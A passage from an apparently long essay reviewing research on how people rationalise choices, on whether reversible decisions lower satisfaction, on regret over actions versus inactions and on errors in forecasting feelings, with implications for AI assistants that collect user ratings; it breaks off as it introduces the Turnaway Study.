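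Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of free-choice experiments with participants whose preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart, and did so more after hard choices than after easy ones. Researchers had taken that pattern as support for dissonance theory, because a hard choice leaves more to justify. But we also learn more about people's existing preferences from a hard choice. If someone rates one poster 9 and another 3, we learn almost nothing new from her choice between them.

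Another way around the problem is to give people a choice that can't reflect what they like. Sharot and colleagues, in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice. According to Izuma and Murayama, participants believed that two destinations had flashed on the screen for two milliseconds, but they had actually seen strings of nonsense letters. Their ratings rose for the destinations they thought they had picked, but not for those a computer picked for them.

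Izuma and Murayama combined four sets of results from studies that dealt with the bias, and estimated the effect of choosing at 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of studies that mostly hadn't dealt with it had put the effect at 0.61. In a much larger analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that corrected for the bias, and estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished failures explained the result. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that someone who had made a choice would show more spreading than someone who hadn't in about 61% of such comparisons.

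People come to like what they choose, but the effect in these experiments is modest, and it is unclear how long it lasts. One team followed up with its participants after three years. Izuma and Murayama point out that the team reported no significant difference from the control condition then, and that the control choices were made three years late, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Suppose a user rates two flats 7, takes one, and rates it 8 a month later. A developer would be wrong to subtract the whole extra point as rationalisation, because some of it may correct a hasty first rating. In that case, her later rating is the better guide to what she wanted all along.

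Choosing something may also have no effect on people's preferences when the choice needs no justification. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large online experiment with lotteries that paid real money. They first paired a lottery with one that was, at random, either obviously better or obviously worse, so that people would reject or accept the first lottery. They then paired the first lottery with a new one, where each had some advantage over the other. People chose the first lottery almost equally often whether they had accepted or rejected it before.

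This experiment counts against the idea that people like things more just because they have chosen them. It doesn't test the dissonance explanation, since nobody who takes the obviously better lottery has to give up anything good. The blind holiday choices seem to support the simpler idea, but a holiday described only by its destination is easy to reinterpret, and people lose nothing by rating it higher. The effect may therefore be stronger when an assistant recommends holidays than when it compares savings accounts, though nobody seems to have tested the two side by side.

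### Acting against one's own opinion

Dissonance researchers have also relied heavily on induced compliance, in which people argue for something they disagree with. For example, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write essays in favour of it. Some read instructions stressing that they are free to refuse, while others just receive the task. According to the theory, those who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should experience more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards the essay's position.

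Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the procedure on a 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group, which had found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In the new test, stressing that people were free to refuse made no significant difference to their opinions. But people who wrote against their own view ended up with different opinions from those who wrote about something neutral.

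The result casts doubt on the theory's claim that people change their attitudes because they feel they acted freely. Writing the essay may have changed opinions for a simpler reason, such as people finding some of their own arguments convincing. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the project, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) concluded that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of induced-compliance experiments.

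The failure doesn't invalidate the evidence from corrected free-choice experiments, where people choose between two things and have to give one up. But it does weaken the argument that people should rationalise most when they feel most responsible, because regret involves self-blame. The largest test of a similar idea found no such effect, although a sentence about being free to refuse is a much weaker reminder of responsibility than having moved one's family to another city.

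### The photographs and the posters

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) proposed that people rationalise a choice more when they cannot undo it. For example, people on a dull date resolve to find someone else, but people with a dull spouse are more likely to decide that the spouse is good-hearted. If people change their view of a bad outcome only after trying and failing to change the outcome itself, being able to undo a choice could delay the psychological immune system or keep it from starting.

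Dissonance theory by itself could predict either result, as Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge. People might justify a final choice more because they know they will have to live with it. But someone who could have swapped and didn't has effectively chosen twice, which might give her more to justify. The new prediction was that people wouldn't foresee that keeping their options open would make them less satisfied with what they chose.

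In the first study, Harvard students took a free photography course. Each student took twelve photographs that meant something to them, made large prints of two in a darkroom, and rated how much they preferred one to the other. The experimenter then asked them to give up one print as an example of student work. The experimenter told some students that the print would go to England straight away and that they couldn't change their minds. The others were told that it would stay for a few days, that they could easily swap it for the other print, and that the experimenter would phone before sending it.

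Forecasters predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later. Experiencers rated the prints by e-mail, on average just under three days after the session. Experiencers whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than those who could still swap. Forecasters expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

The analysis included 55 of the 64 students. Only 25 of those 55 were experiencers, 13 with a final choice and 12 who could swap. Gilbert and Ebert left out nine students, including six who returned the questionnaire too late and the only experiencer who swapped. Without that person, the study can measure the downside of having an option and not using it, but not how much the option helps those who need it.

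The experiencers rated their prints again about eleven days after the session, long after the chance to swap had expired. Their ratings had hardly changed since the first e-mail. The difference between the two groups in how much their ratings had changed since before the choice was now only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but it hadn't obviously disappeared. If the difference is real, the passing of a deadline may not restore the lost satisfaction, at least not within a week.

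Another possible explanation for the result is that students who knew their choice was final chose more carefully and ended up with the print they liked more. By Chen and Risen's argument, ratings also spread further when people's choices match their preferences more closely, so careful choosers would seem to have rationalised more even if neither group had rationalised at all.

In a second study, Gilbert and Ebert told people about the chance to swap only after they had chosen, so that it could not affect how carefully they chose. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose either their third-ranked or fourth-ranked poster to take home. The experimenter then told some that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month, and others that the choice was final. The 29 experiencers then wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them again. The 31 forecasters predicted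 how they would rank them after the writing.

The 14 experiencers whose choice was final moved their poster up the ranking, while the 15 who could exchange theirs did not (p = 0.05 for the difference). Forecasters again expected no effect. The rise in the first group alone isn't evidence of rationalisation, because the bias that Chen and Risen identified could push a chosen poster up in either group. The difference between the groups is better evidence, since neither group knew about the exchange when they chose.

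In the last study, Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the one that allowed an exchange, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it. Most therefore chose the condition in which participants had not come to like their posters more.

These studies provide only limited evidence that people are happier when they can't change their minds, though they are often cited as showing it. The evidence comes from 54 experiencers across two experiments, and the results only just reached significance. Significant results from small experiments also tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. The claim that people fail to foresee that being able to change their minds will make them less happy is based partly on finding no effect among about 30 forecasters in each study, which is too few to rule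 out a modest one. Both experiments measured how much people liked a picture, so they provide no direct evidence about regret.

### Later work on reversible choices

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have been published, but psychologists led by Lottie Bullens at the University of Amsterdam have studied the same effect in other ways. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), they found that words about deciding came to mind more easily while people could still change a decision. In a second experiment, making a reversible decision reduced people's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it. Those people also reported more regret, and the reduction in working memory statistically accounted for the increase.

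The effect could also have an explanation that doesn't depend on the psychological immune system. A person who might still return a coat has to keep comparing it with the alternatives, and the comparing may itself be unpleasant. However, the photography students said they had thought about their prints about equally often whether or not they could swap them. Either those who could swap thought about their prints more than they realised, or this explanation doesn't apply to that study.

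Bullens and colleagues' later work fits rationalisation better. In the three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013), making a final choice led people to think of the good points of what they had chosen and the bad points of what they had rejected. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review from the same line of research, concludes that earlier studies "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions.

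Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found in two studies that being able to reverse a decision lowered satisfaction less when people chose on taste than when they chose on quality. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, since choosing between a Monet and a Van Gogh poster is clearly a matter of taste. Perhaps the students judged the posters on quality, or perhaps the original effect was partly chance.

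There is more agreement that people like to keep their options open. The researcher Shiner described the poster experiment to another group of students, and most also preferred the reversible version, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*. The preference was especially common among maximisers, people who look for the best option rather than settle for one that is good enough. But some of the most extreme maximisers preferred a final choice, to cope with their anxiety about deciding. They may have recognised a benefit of final choices that the forecasters in the photography study missed.

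### Actions and failures to act

People may also rationalise what they did more readily than what they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich, Victoria Medvec and Serena Chen tested this in 1995 with a version of the Monty Hall game that used boxes instead of doors. They gave every player a modest prize, whether the player had stayed with the first box or switched. Players who had switched put a higher price on the prize than those who had stayed, perhaps because they had more need to find something good in it. But players chose for themselves whether to switch, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the Central Washington game, staying also didn't bring detectably more regret than switching.

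There are still good reasons to expect people to rationalise actions more than failures to act. Switching away from the right box feels like throwing the prize away, so it threatens the player's self-esteem more than staying with the wrong box does, and gives a stronger motive to rationalise. An action also gives people more real experience in which to find benefits. Someone who took a dull job in another city can be glad of the colleagues she met there, while someone who turned it down can only imagine the life she would have had, and people often imagine the option they rejected as better than it was. Failures to act can also remain reversible for longer. A person who never learned the piano can still start next year, and if Gilbert and Ebert are right, she may put off making peace with not having learned for as long as she still can.

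If people make peace with their actions sooner, regret about failures to act should become relatively more important with time. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec reported that actions caused more pain in the short term, but failures to act caused more regret in the long run. When asked about recent regrets, 53% of people said an action troubled them more. When asked about their whole lives, 84% chose something they hadn't done, though the news site Silicon Canals points out that this much-quoted figure comes from only 32 people.

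Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Three of the studies supported the pattern, with weaker effects than the originals. The fourth, in which people recalled real decisions from their own lives, did not. This failure is awkward because advisers most need to know how people feel about their own decisions.

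Richardson and Gilovich (2023) studied how regrets vary with time in a field study, *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. According to Silicon Canals, it involved about 2,600 people and found that the balance shifted from actions towards failures to act as people looked further back. But failures to act didn't clearly dominate lifetime regrets. The shift therefore seems better supported than the popular claim that people end up regretting mainly what they didn't do.

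Even a regret that lasts may not hurt much. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about not acting are mostly wistful and not very troubling, while Gilovich and Medvec thought that the pain lingers. In 1998 the three examined the question together in *Varieties of Regret*. They found that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger, and reported considerable common ground about the rest. If a user says she regrets never having moved abroad, an assistant would need to know whether this is a pleasant daydream or a real source of unhappiness before giving it much weight.

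Whether people rationalise an action may also depend on how good their reasons were. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) proposes that people who acted for a good reason defend their choice during a temporary setback, such as a fall in the price of a share that may still recover. If an assistant asks for feedback during such a setback, users who acted may defend their decision and answer less frankly than users who did nothing.

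The timing of feedback could therefore favour one kind of advice over another. If people regret actions more than inactions at first, a developer who collects ratings after a week will see more regret from users who followed advice to change jobs than from equally disappointed users who followed advice to stay. After ten years the difference might shrink or reverse. Correcting ratings by a fixed amount would be unwise because the replications are mixed, but comparing the two kinds of advice at several points in time would reveal any shift.

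### Free returns and final sales

An assistant that helps people shop often has to choose between a seller that takes returns and a cheaper one that doesn't. Most users will want the option to return, and it protects them from real mistakes, but it may also leave them a little less satisfied with what they keep. Whether the option is worth having depends mainly on how likely a mistake is.

Suppose a buyer rates headphones that suit her 8 out of 10 and headphones that don't suit her 3. If she can return a bad pair, she always ends up with a good one, but keeping the choice open lowers her satisfaction by 0.3 points, so she averages 7.7. If the sale is final and the chance of a bad pair is 10%, she averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, so she is better off with the right to return. If the chance is only 2%, she averages 7.9 and is better off with the final sale. The two are equal at 6%. These numbers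 are invented, and nobody knows precisely enough how much an open choice reduces satisfaction to do this calculation for real. But the example suggests that the right to return matters most for unfamiliar or unpredictable purchases, and that someone buying the same shoes for the third time could do without it. Gilbert and Ebert make a similar point about homes, jobs and marriage partners, where people who know little about an option beforehand may gain a great deal from being able to choose again.

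Now suppose that buyers who are stuck with a bad pair come to terms with it and rate it 5. With a 10% chance of a bad pair, the average rating after a final sale rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, the same as with free returns. The ratings no longer show any advantage in being able to return the headphones, although one buyer in ten now owns a pair that doesn't suit her. If these buyers rated their pairs any higher, a system that learned from the ratings would start to recommend final sales because its users had come to terms with its mistakes.

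The same caution applies to the woman who moved to another city. If her old employer had kept her job open for a year, she might have gone on comparing the two lives and reported a regret of 5 instead of 3, even though the move would have been no better or worse and she would have been safer because she could go back. A developer who compares regret scores across users should therefore record whether each user could still undo the decision when they answered.

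## Follow-up studies of real setbacks and the dispute over the size of the error

Psychologists have also studied people after setbacks more serious than taking home the wrong poster, such as breakups, career failures and lost elections. People have more to explain away after these events and more time to do it. Most of these studies measured happiness instead of regret. They found large forecasting errors, but researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from the wording of the questions.

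### Six setbacks

*Immune neglect* describes six studies that compared how people expected to feel after a bad event with how people reported feeling after it. The same people gave both answers in only two of the studies.

| Setback and measure | Predicted | Reported | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup: happiness two months later (1 to 7) | 3.89 | 5.42 | No |
| Refusal of tenure: happiness over the next five years (1 to 7) | 3.42 | 4.71 | No |
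| Election defeat: happiness a month later (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Dull personality type, according to a computer: happiness after five minutes (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 5.31 | No |
| Dull personality type, according to two clinicians | 4.36 | 3.80 | No |
| Story of a child's death, carers at fault: rise in distress (scale of 1 to 9) | 2.21 | 0.12 | No |
| Story of a child's death, carers blameless | 2.42 | 1.34 | No |
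| Job rejection by one ill-informed judge: change in happiness after ten minutes (scale of 1 to 10) | −1.90 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Job rejection by three well-informed judges | −2.00 | −1.26 | Yes |

The breakup study used answers from 532 students in Texas. The 194 who had never been through a breakup expected one to leave them much less happy. But the 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months were about as happy as that group, which averaged 5.27. Students predicted their happiness in a new relationship more accurately. Those without a partner expected an average of 5.79 six months into one, close to the 5.91 that students in fairly new relationships reported.

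Comparing different people is risky here because students who take rejection badly may cling to their partners or avoid relationships altogether. Those who had never had a breakup might therefore have suffered more from one. Some of them may also have imagined a partner leaving them, while some of the students who had been through a breakup had ended the relationship themselves. Eastwick and colleagues (2008) followed the same people through their breakups, which removes the first problem. They measured feelings at several points to separate errors about the strength of the distress from errors about how quickly it would fade. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) lists this study among those in which people overestimated their feelings even when the question was about the event itself.

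The second study dealt with tenure, the permanent post that a university gives or refuses an assistant professor after several years. Current assistant professors expected to average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal and 5.90 over the five years after a success, a gap of about two and a half points. Among former assistant professors who had received their decision within the past five years, the gap was about half a point (4.71 and 5.24). Forecasts for the sixth to tenth years were accurate.

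However, only seven people in the study had failed to get tenure in the previous five years, and their ratings varied widely. The published comparison with the forecasts (p = 0.04) assumes that ratings vary equally in both groups. A test without that assumption gives t ≈ 1.6, so the difference could well be due to chance. The assistant professors who most dreaded a refusal may also have worked hardest to avoid one, in which case those who were refused would mostly be people who minded less.

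Voters can't decide an election by themselves, so the third study avoids this problem. The researchers questioned 57 people leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, were happier than they had expected. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, and raised their rating of him from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7 before he had even taken office. They hadn't foreseen this change of opinion. (The paper's text and table disagree about whether ten or fifteen of the 25 voters were on the losing side.)

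### Setbacks that are easy to explain away

In these three studies, people may have overlooked the rest of their lives as well as their own coping. The other three were laboratory experiments that left only a few minutes for anything else to happen. The researchers varied how easy it was to explain the setback away and tested whether forecasters allowed for this.

In one experiment, students read descriptions of three personality types and were told that theirs was the dullest. Some heard that a computer program had classified them, which the researchers expected them to find easy to dismiss. Others heard that two experienced clinicians had agreed on the classification. Among students who thought well of themselves, those given the computer's verdict were happier five minutes later than those given the clinicians' verdict. Forecasters did not predict this difference, and if anything thought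 the computer's verdict would hurt more. Students who thought less well of themselves reacted the same way to both, perhaps because they had expected a poor result.

The clinicians' verdict left people slightly less happy than forecasters had predicted, so this experiment doesn't show that people always overestimate. It is also very small, since two of the four groups of students with a high opinion of themselves had only five members. The difference between the two verdicts fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

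The job experiment is better evidence because the same women made forecasts and were then rejected. They applied for a $25 job trying out products. Some believed that one business student would decide, using barely relevant questions. Others believed that three students would judge them independently, using clearly relevant questions, and that they would be rejected only if all three found them unsuitable. Both groups expected to feel equally bad. Right after the rejection this was roughly true, but ten minutes later the women with the single judge had fully recovered and the others had not. Other women, who made no forecasts, reported similar feelings, so there was no sign that forecasting had raised the later reports, as it may have done in the Monty Hall experiment.

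The newspaper story produced a similar pattern. Readers were less upset by a child's death when the parents and babysitter were at fault, while people who had read only a summary expected to be equally upset either way.

The forecasters' failure to predict these differences is the paper's strongest evidence for immune neglect, because a general habit of exaggeration can't explain it. The differences also confirm that no single correction fits every forecast. On average, forecasts needed a correction of 0.74 points for the women with three judges and 1.90 points for those with one.

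### What "in general" means

In a typical follow-up study, forecasters imagine their candidate has lost and predict how happy they will be in general. Weeks later, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues argued that many forecasters take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the election, in which case their predictions and later reports are about different feelings.

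The researchers tested this with 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of John McCain predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about his victory. After he won, some students rated their general happiness and others rated how happy they were about the result. McCain supporters who answered the general question were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. Those who answered the specific question were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Obama supporters also overestimated their general happiness, but slightly underestimated how happy they would be about the result.

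In a second study, researchers asked students what they had taken the general question to mean. At least three-quarters chose an interpretation specifically about the election, and those students had predicted more happiness than the rest.

A third study used a clearer question. Students predicted their feelings after an exam, but some first said how happy they would be about the mark and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made it clear that the next question was about their happiness in general, not just about the mark. For a disappointing mark, these students predicted a general happiness of 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.33 among the others. The clearer question reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

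Levine and colleagues then combined the results of earlier research. The error was largest when researchers asked a general question some time after the event, and much smaller when they asked about the event itself or asked immediately afterward.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this review left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly and miscoded some. They also objected that it pooled conditions meant to have opposite effects, such as a standard forecast and one designed to be more accurate. They thought focalism could explain why the students read the general question as they did, since someone who expects an event to dominate her life may naturally think the question is about that event.

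Levine's team replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). The choice of studies and coding clearly affects the estimated error. For specific questions asked straight after an event, the original review had put the average error at about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert put it at 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most controversial studies. For specific questions after a delay, the estimates were 0.37 and 0.53, respectively. But with either side's coding, the error was larger for general questions after a delay. The students who cared most about the election were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against focalism as the reason for the misreading.

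Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. They disagree mainly about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event.

Levine and colleagues examined this with a new version of the 1998 experiment about a child's death. Forecasters who read a summary predicted distress of 4.92 out of 9. People who read the whole story averaged 4.33 if they rated their feelings immediately. The average fell to 3.41 among those who first answered two questions about the writing, as readers had in the original experiment, and to 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. The researchers conclude that people can predict their immediate reaction, but that even a short distraction before the rating makes the forecast look wrong.

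The immediate reaction was still 0.59 points weaker than the forecast. This gap wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16), but it would have been without the correction (p ≈ 0.04). The women in the 1998 job experiment also overestimated how unhappy they would be immediately after the rejection, by about a point and a half out of 10. So people probably exaggerate their first reaction somewhat, though less than they exaggerate the later effect on their mood.

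The quick drop during the video resembles Sevdalis and Harvey's finding that solving a few anagrams lowers the regret people report. Neither experiment shows whether the feeling has gone or would return as soon as people were reminded of the event. This matters for advice because a rare feeling can still be terrible. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents whose child died years ago. The parents may generally feel much as they did before the death, but they may still be in extreme distress whenever they think about it, and they have every reason to keep protecting their other children.

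### Strength, frequency and mood

Later studies used separate questions for how strong a feeling would be, how often people would have it and how much it would affect their overall mood. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) did this with 643 students waiting for an exam mark and 706 people before the 2016 US presidential election. The table shows how far, on average, forecasts exceeded later reports.

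| Question | Exam mark | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, with the usual wording | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| Strength of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Frequency of that feeling | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The election study used eleven-point scales for frequency and mood and nine-point scales for the other measures, which makes the errors in predicting frequency and mood look slightly larger than they are. Even so, people were far better at predicting how strong their feelings would be than how often they would have them. Their error in predicting mood also grew, from 0.84 points a few days after the election to 1.76 points three weeks later. This is what one would expect if people recover but don't account for that recovery in their predictions.

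Lench and colleagues then used laboratory rejections to look for causes. Students who spent ten minutes writing about their plans for the next day felt unhappy about the rejection less often than they had predicted, while those who wrote about the rejection itself did not. In another experiment, students who lost the chance to earn $5 overestimated the strength of their unhappiness by 1.26 points, but those who lost the chance to earn $100 made no clear error. Games with small prizes may therefore exaggerate how badly people predict the strength of their feelings about serious losses. But even the $100 group didn't think the rejection was very important, so losing a career is far more serious than anything the experiment tested.

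Carlson, Levine and Lench (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, followed 178 American medical students through Match Day, when they learn which hospital programme they will train in. The students' forecasts of how intensely happy they would be had no significant error (7.64 predicted, 7.53 reported, out of 9). They slightly overestimated how often they would feel happy, and overestimated to a greater degree how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood. Since 95% of them thought their match was good news, the study provides little evidence about setbacks. Forecasts were less accurate among students who matched with a programme lower on their list.

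The students also said that they had relied more on the expected strength of their feelings than on frequency or duration when ranking the programmes. Carlson and colleagues see this as sensible, because strength is what people predict most accurately. Students who had predicted the strength of their happiness more accurately were more satisfied with their programme several months later. Puzzlingly, so were those who had predicted its frequency less accurately. All the predictors together explained only 8% of the differences in satisfaction, so this is weak evidence that better forecasts lead to better choices.

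Some predictions of how strongly people will feel may stay accurate for years. Doré and colleagues (2016) used a ten-year study of people's memories of the September 11, 2001, attacks and their feelings about them, in which participants also predicted their future feelings. Lench and colleagues cite the results as evidence that people can predict how strongly they will feel when an event comes to mind after a delay. But these participants already knew how the attacks had made them feel, while someone considering a first divorce or a first move abroad has no such experience to draw on.

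### The wrong numbers in the right order

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each thinking of leaving a secure job. They predict regrets of 9, 7 and 5 out of 10 if it goes badly. It does, and a year later they report 6, 4 and 2. Each overestimated their regret by 3 points, but the order of their forecasts was correct: Ana regretted it most and Carla least. A system that recommends jobs could subtract 3 points from such forecasts and still use them to decide whom to protect. It might suggest that Ana, but not Carla, ask for a year's unpaid leave before resigning.

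The opposite can also happen. If the three had reported regrets of 3, 7 and 11 on a longer scale, their average forecast would have been exactly right, but the system would have protected the wrong person. A study that reports only the average error therefore can't show whether individual forecasts are useful. Researchers also need to know how closely forecasts correlate with later feelings.

Estimates of the correlation between predicted and experienced feelings vary widely. Levine and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies that found an average correlation of only 0.28. In their own election study, the correlation was 0.30 when people later rated their general happiness and 0.89 when they rated their happiness about the result. The second figure is inflated because it combines supporters of both candidates, and Obama's supporters were predictably happier about his victory. A rough calculation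 from the published averages suggests that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55. The rest must come from people correctly predicting how their feelings would compare with those of others on their own side.

The correlation between forecast and later regret determines how much a recommender should adjust its estimate for each user's forecast. Suppose that, among earlier users whose choice went badly, forecasts of regret averaged 7 and later ratings averaged 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. A new user forecasts 9, which is 2 points above average. With a correlation of 0.28, the best estimate of her later regret if things go badly is 4 + 0.28 × 2, or about 4.6, which is close to the average rating. With a correlation of 0.89, it is 4 + 0.89 × 2, or about 5.8.

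However, forecasts that correctly rank how bad different people will feel may still misrank one person's options. The women in the job experiment expected the fair and unfair rejections to feel equally bad, and were wrong. If one of a user's options would leave her with a good excuse and the other would not, her two forecasts may need very different corrections, even if her forecasts usually compare well with other people's.

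### Why people repeat the mistake

*Immune neglect* suggests several reasons why people don't notice that they recover from disappointments, even though everyone has had them. People rarely make a precise forecast that experience could contradict. Even when they do, they need to remember it correctly, and memory for past expectations is unreliable. A woman who predicted a regret of 8 and now feels 3 may believe that she only ever expected a 4, which leaves her almost no error to learn from.

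When people do notice an error, they may draw too narrow a lesson from it. Someone who enjoyed a roller coaster she had dreaded may decide that it looked higher than it was, without concluding that she copes better than she thinks. People also avoid what they fear most, so they seldom find out that those fears were exaggerated. Someone who stays at home because she expects to be miserable abroad cannot compare her forecast with how she would have felt.

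People can learn to predict their feelings more accurately under the right conditions. The paper cites research on people with claustrophobia, who tend to expect more fear in a small space than they feel. When researchers had them predict their fear and then enter the space, their predictions became more accurate within a few attempts. Those who had predicted too little fear usually corrected themselves after one attempt. This may partly explain why overestimates are more common, since an unexpectedly bad experience is harder to ignore than an unexpectedly mild one.

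An AI assistant could help by saving a user's forecast of how she will feel and later showing it next to how she says she feels. It should ask for the later rating before showing her the forecast, which might influence her answer. But people rarely choose a career, so they would have to learn mostly from smaller decisions, and what they learn might not apply to bigger ones.

### Better forecasts

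*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) examined why the football fans who wrote out their plans for a later day made more moderate forecasts. In the first study, with 88 fans, writing out the plans made no difference to how happy or unhappy people expected to be straight after the match, but it moderated their forecasts for the following three days. The fans who wrote out their plans also expected to think less about the match on those days, and this statistically accounted for their more moderate forecasts.

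This helps to answer the earlier worry that writing out a plan merely interfered with the fans' judgement. If it had, it should also have affected their forecasts for the day of the match. The exercise therefore seems worthwhile for the woman with the job offer, although it only reduced the fans' error. Levine and colleagues' clearer wording is even easier to use. An assistant could ask her how bad she would feel when she thought about the move, and then how much it would affect her life as a whole.

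Asking someone who has already been through an event can also improve a forecast. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man made more accurate predictions than women who had seen his profile and photograph. People nevertheless expected the profile and photograph to be more useful.

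An assistant with many users could offer such reports for far more than dates, including moves to a new city. But the reports will be too cheerful if the people who hated the city have already moved back and stopped using the service. They also include whatever coping has taken place, so they predict what the user would probably say in a year, not whether the move would be good for her. And moves vary more from person to person than speed dates, which last minutes and are much the same for everyone. A move that suits a single person may be a disaster for someone with elderly parents nearby.

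### From unhappiness to regret

None of the six 1998 studies measured regret, and most of their setbacks resulted from other people's decisions. An assistant professor who is denied tenure may regret not having published more, but the committee made the decision. A general happiness rating can't separate this regret from disappointment, anger or worry about money. The gap of more than a point after being denied tenure therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much people exaggerate regret.

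Levine's criticism applies less to regret than to happiness. A question about regret names the decision, so forecasters and experiencers are at least thinking about the same thing. This might be one reason the error about affective regret in the first Monty Hall experiment was about as small as the error Lench's students made about the strength of their feelings. Some error remained even when the questions matched, so the wording can't fully explain it.

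People probably also mispredict how often they will feel regret, though researchers would need to test this directly. People who overestimate how often they will think about an election are likely to overestimate how often they will think about a job they left. The woman who predicted a regret of 8 might be nearly right about how bad she will feel on evenings when she compares her old life with her new one, but quite wrong about how many such evenings there will be. If she expects one every day and has one a month, her forecast greatly exaggerates her total regret, even though each evening is as bad as she feared.

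The evidence about excuses also seems relevant, because blaming someone else reduces regret directly. A user who followed an AI assistant's bad advice may blame the assistant, much as the students could dismiss a computer's verdict on their personality. She might then report less regret than someone who made the same bad choice alone, and a developer who looked only at regret scores would give the assistant credit for the difference.

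*Immune neglect* acknowledges that people can also underestimate their regret, as when someone turns down a job or a proposal of marriage and then feels years of regret that she never anticipated. An assistant that routinely discounted forecasts of regret would serve such a person badly, because her forecast was already too low.

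## What people report after medical and other major life decisions

Most people in the follow-up studies had little say in the setback they suffered. Patients, by contrast, often choose their treatment, and medical researchers have asked thousands of them whether they regret it. These studies show how much regret people report after decisions with serious consequences, but they rarely include forecasts, so they can't measure how far people overestimate their regret. Most patients report little regret, but people with opposite outcomes can report equally little.

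### Regret among patients

Medical researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire scored from 0 (no regret) to 100. A 2016 systematic review covered 59 studies that used the scale with people making real health decisions. The average score was 16.5, and the typical study reported an average of about 14. The reviewers concluded that regret was often low but was high after some decisions.

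Average regret can be low even when a minority of people feel strong regret. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average regret score was 11.7, but half the patients scored 5 or less. About 43% reported no regret and 45% reported mild regret, while 12% scored 30 or more. The most regretful patients often mentioned a referral to a surgeon, a treatment for spinal compression, or starting or staying on a medicine.

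Regret was much more common in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a 2025 survey of 1,373 Canadians with chronic pain. Their regret scores averaged 28.8, and half of them scored above 25. The average was highest, at 41.2, among people whose most difficult decision had been whether to stop a treatment. The survey asked about each person's most difficult decision, which would raise the scores. Continuing pain may also keep reminding people of what they chose.

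According to the 2016 review, patients tended to regret a decision more if they had felt torn when making it, were less satisfied with it, had worse physical results or were more anxious. Szproch and Maguire, who reviewed 72 studies of people treated for cancer, also linked regret to physical health, the type of treatment and an unsatisfactory decision-making process. Dissatisfaction with a decision is nearly the same as regret, so it explains little. Knowing that someone feels torn is more useful to an adviser, who can ask about it beforehand. But people may feel torn because all their options are bad, and then reassuring them would not prevent the regret.

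### The Turnaway Study

The Turnaway Study followed American women who had sought an abortion, including some whom clinics turned away because their pregnancies were too far along. Both sides of the American abortion debate have argued over its results. It is one of the few studies of a major decision that asked people for years afterwards how they felt about the outcome, and that included both those who got what they chose and those who were denied it.

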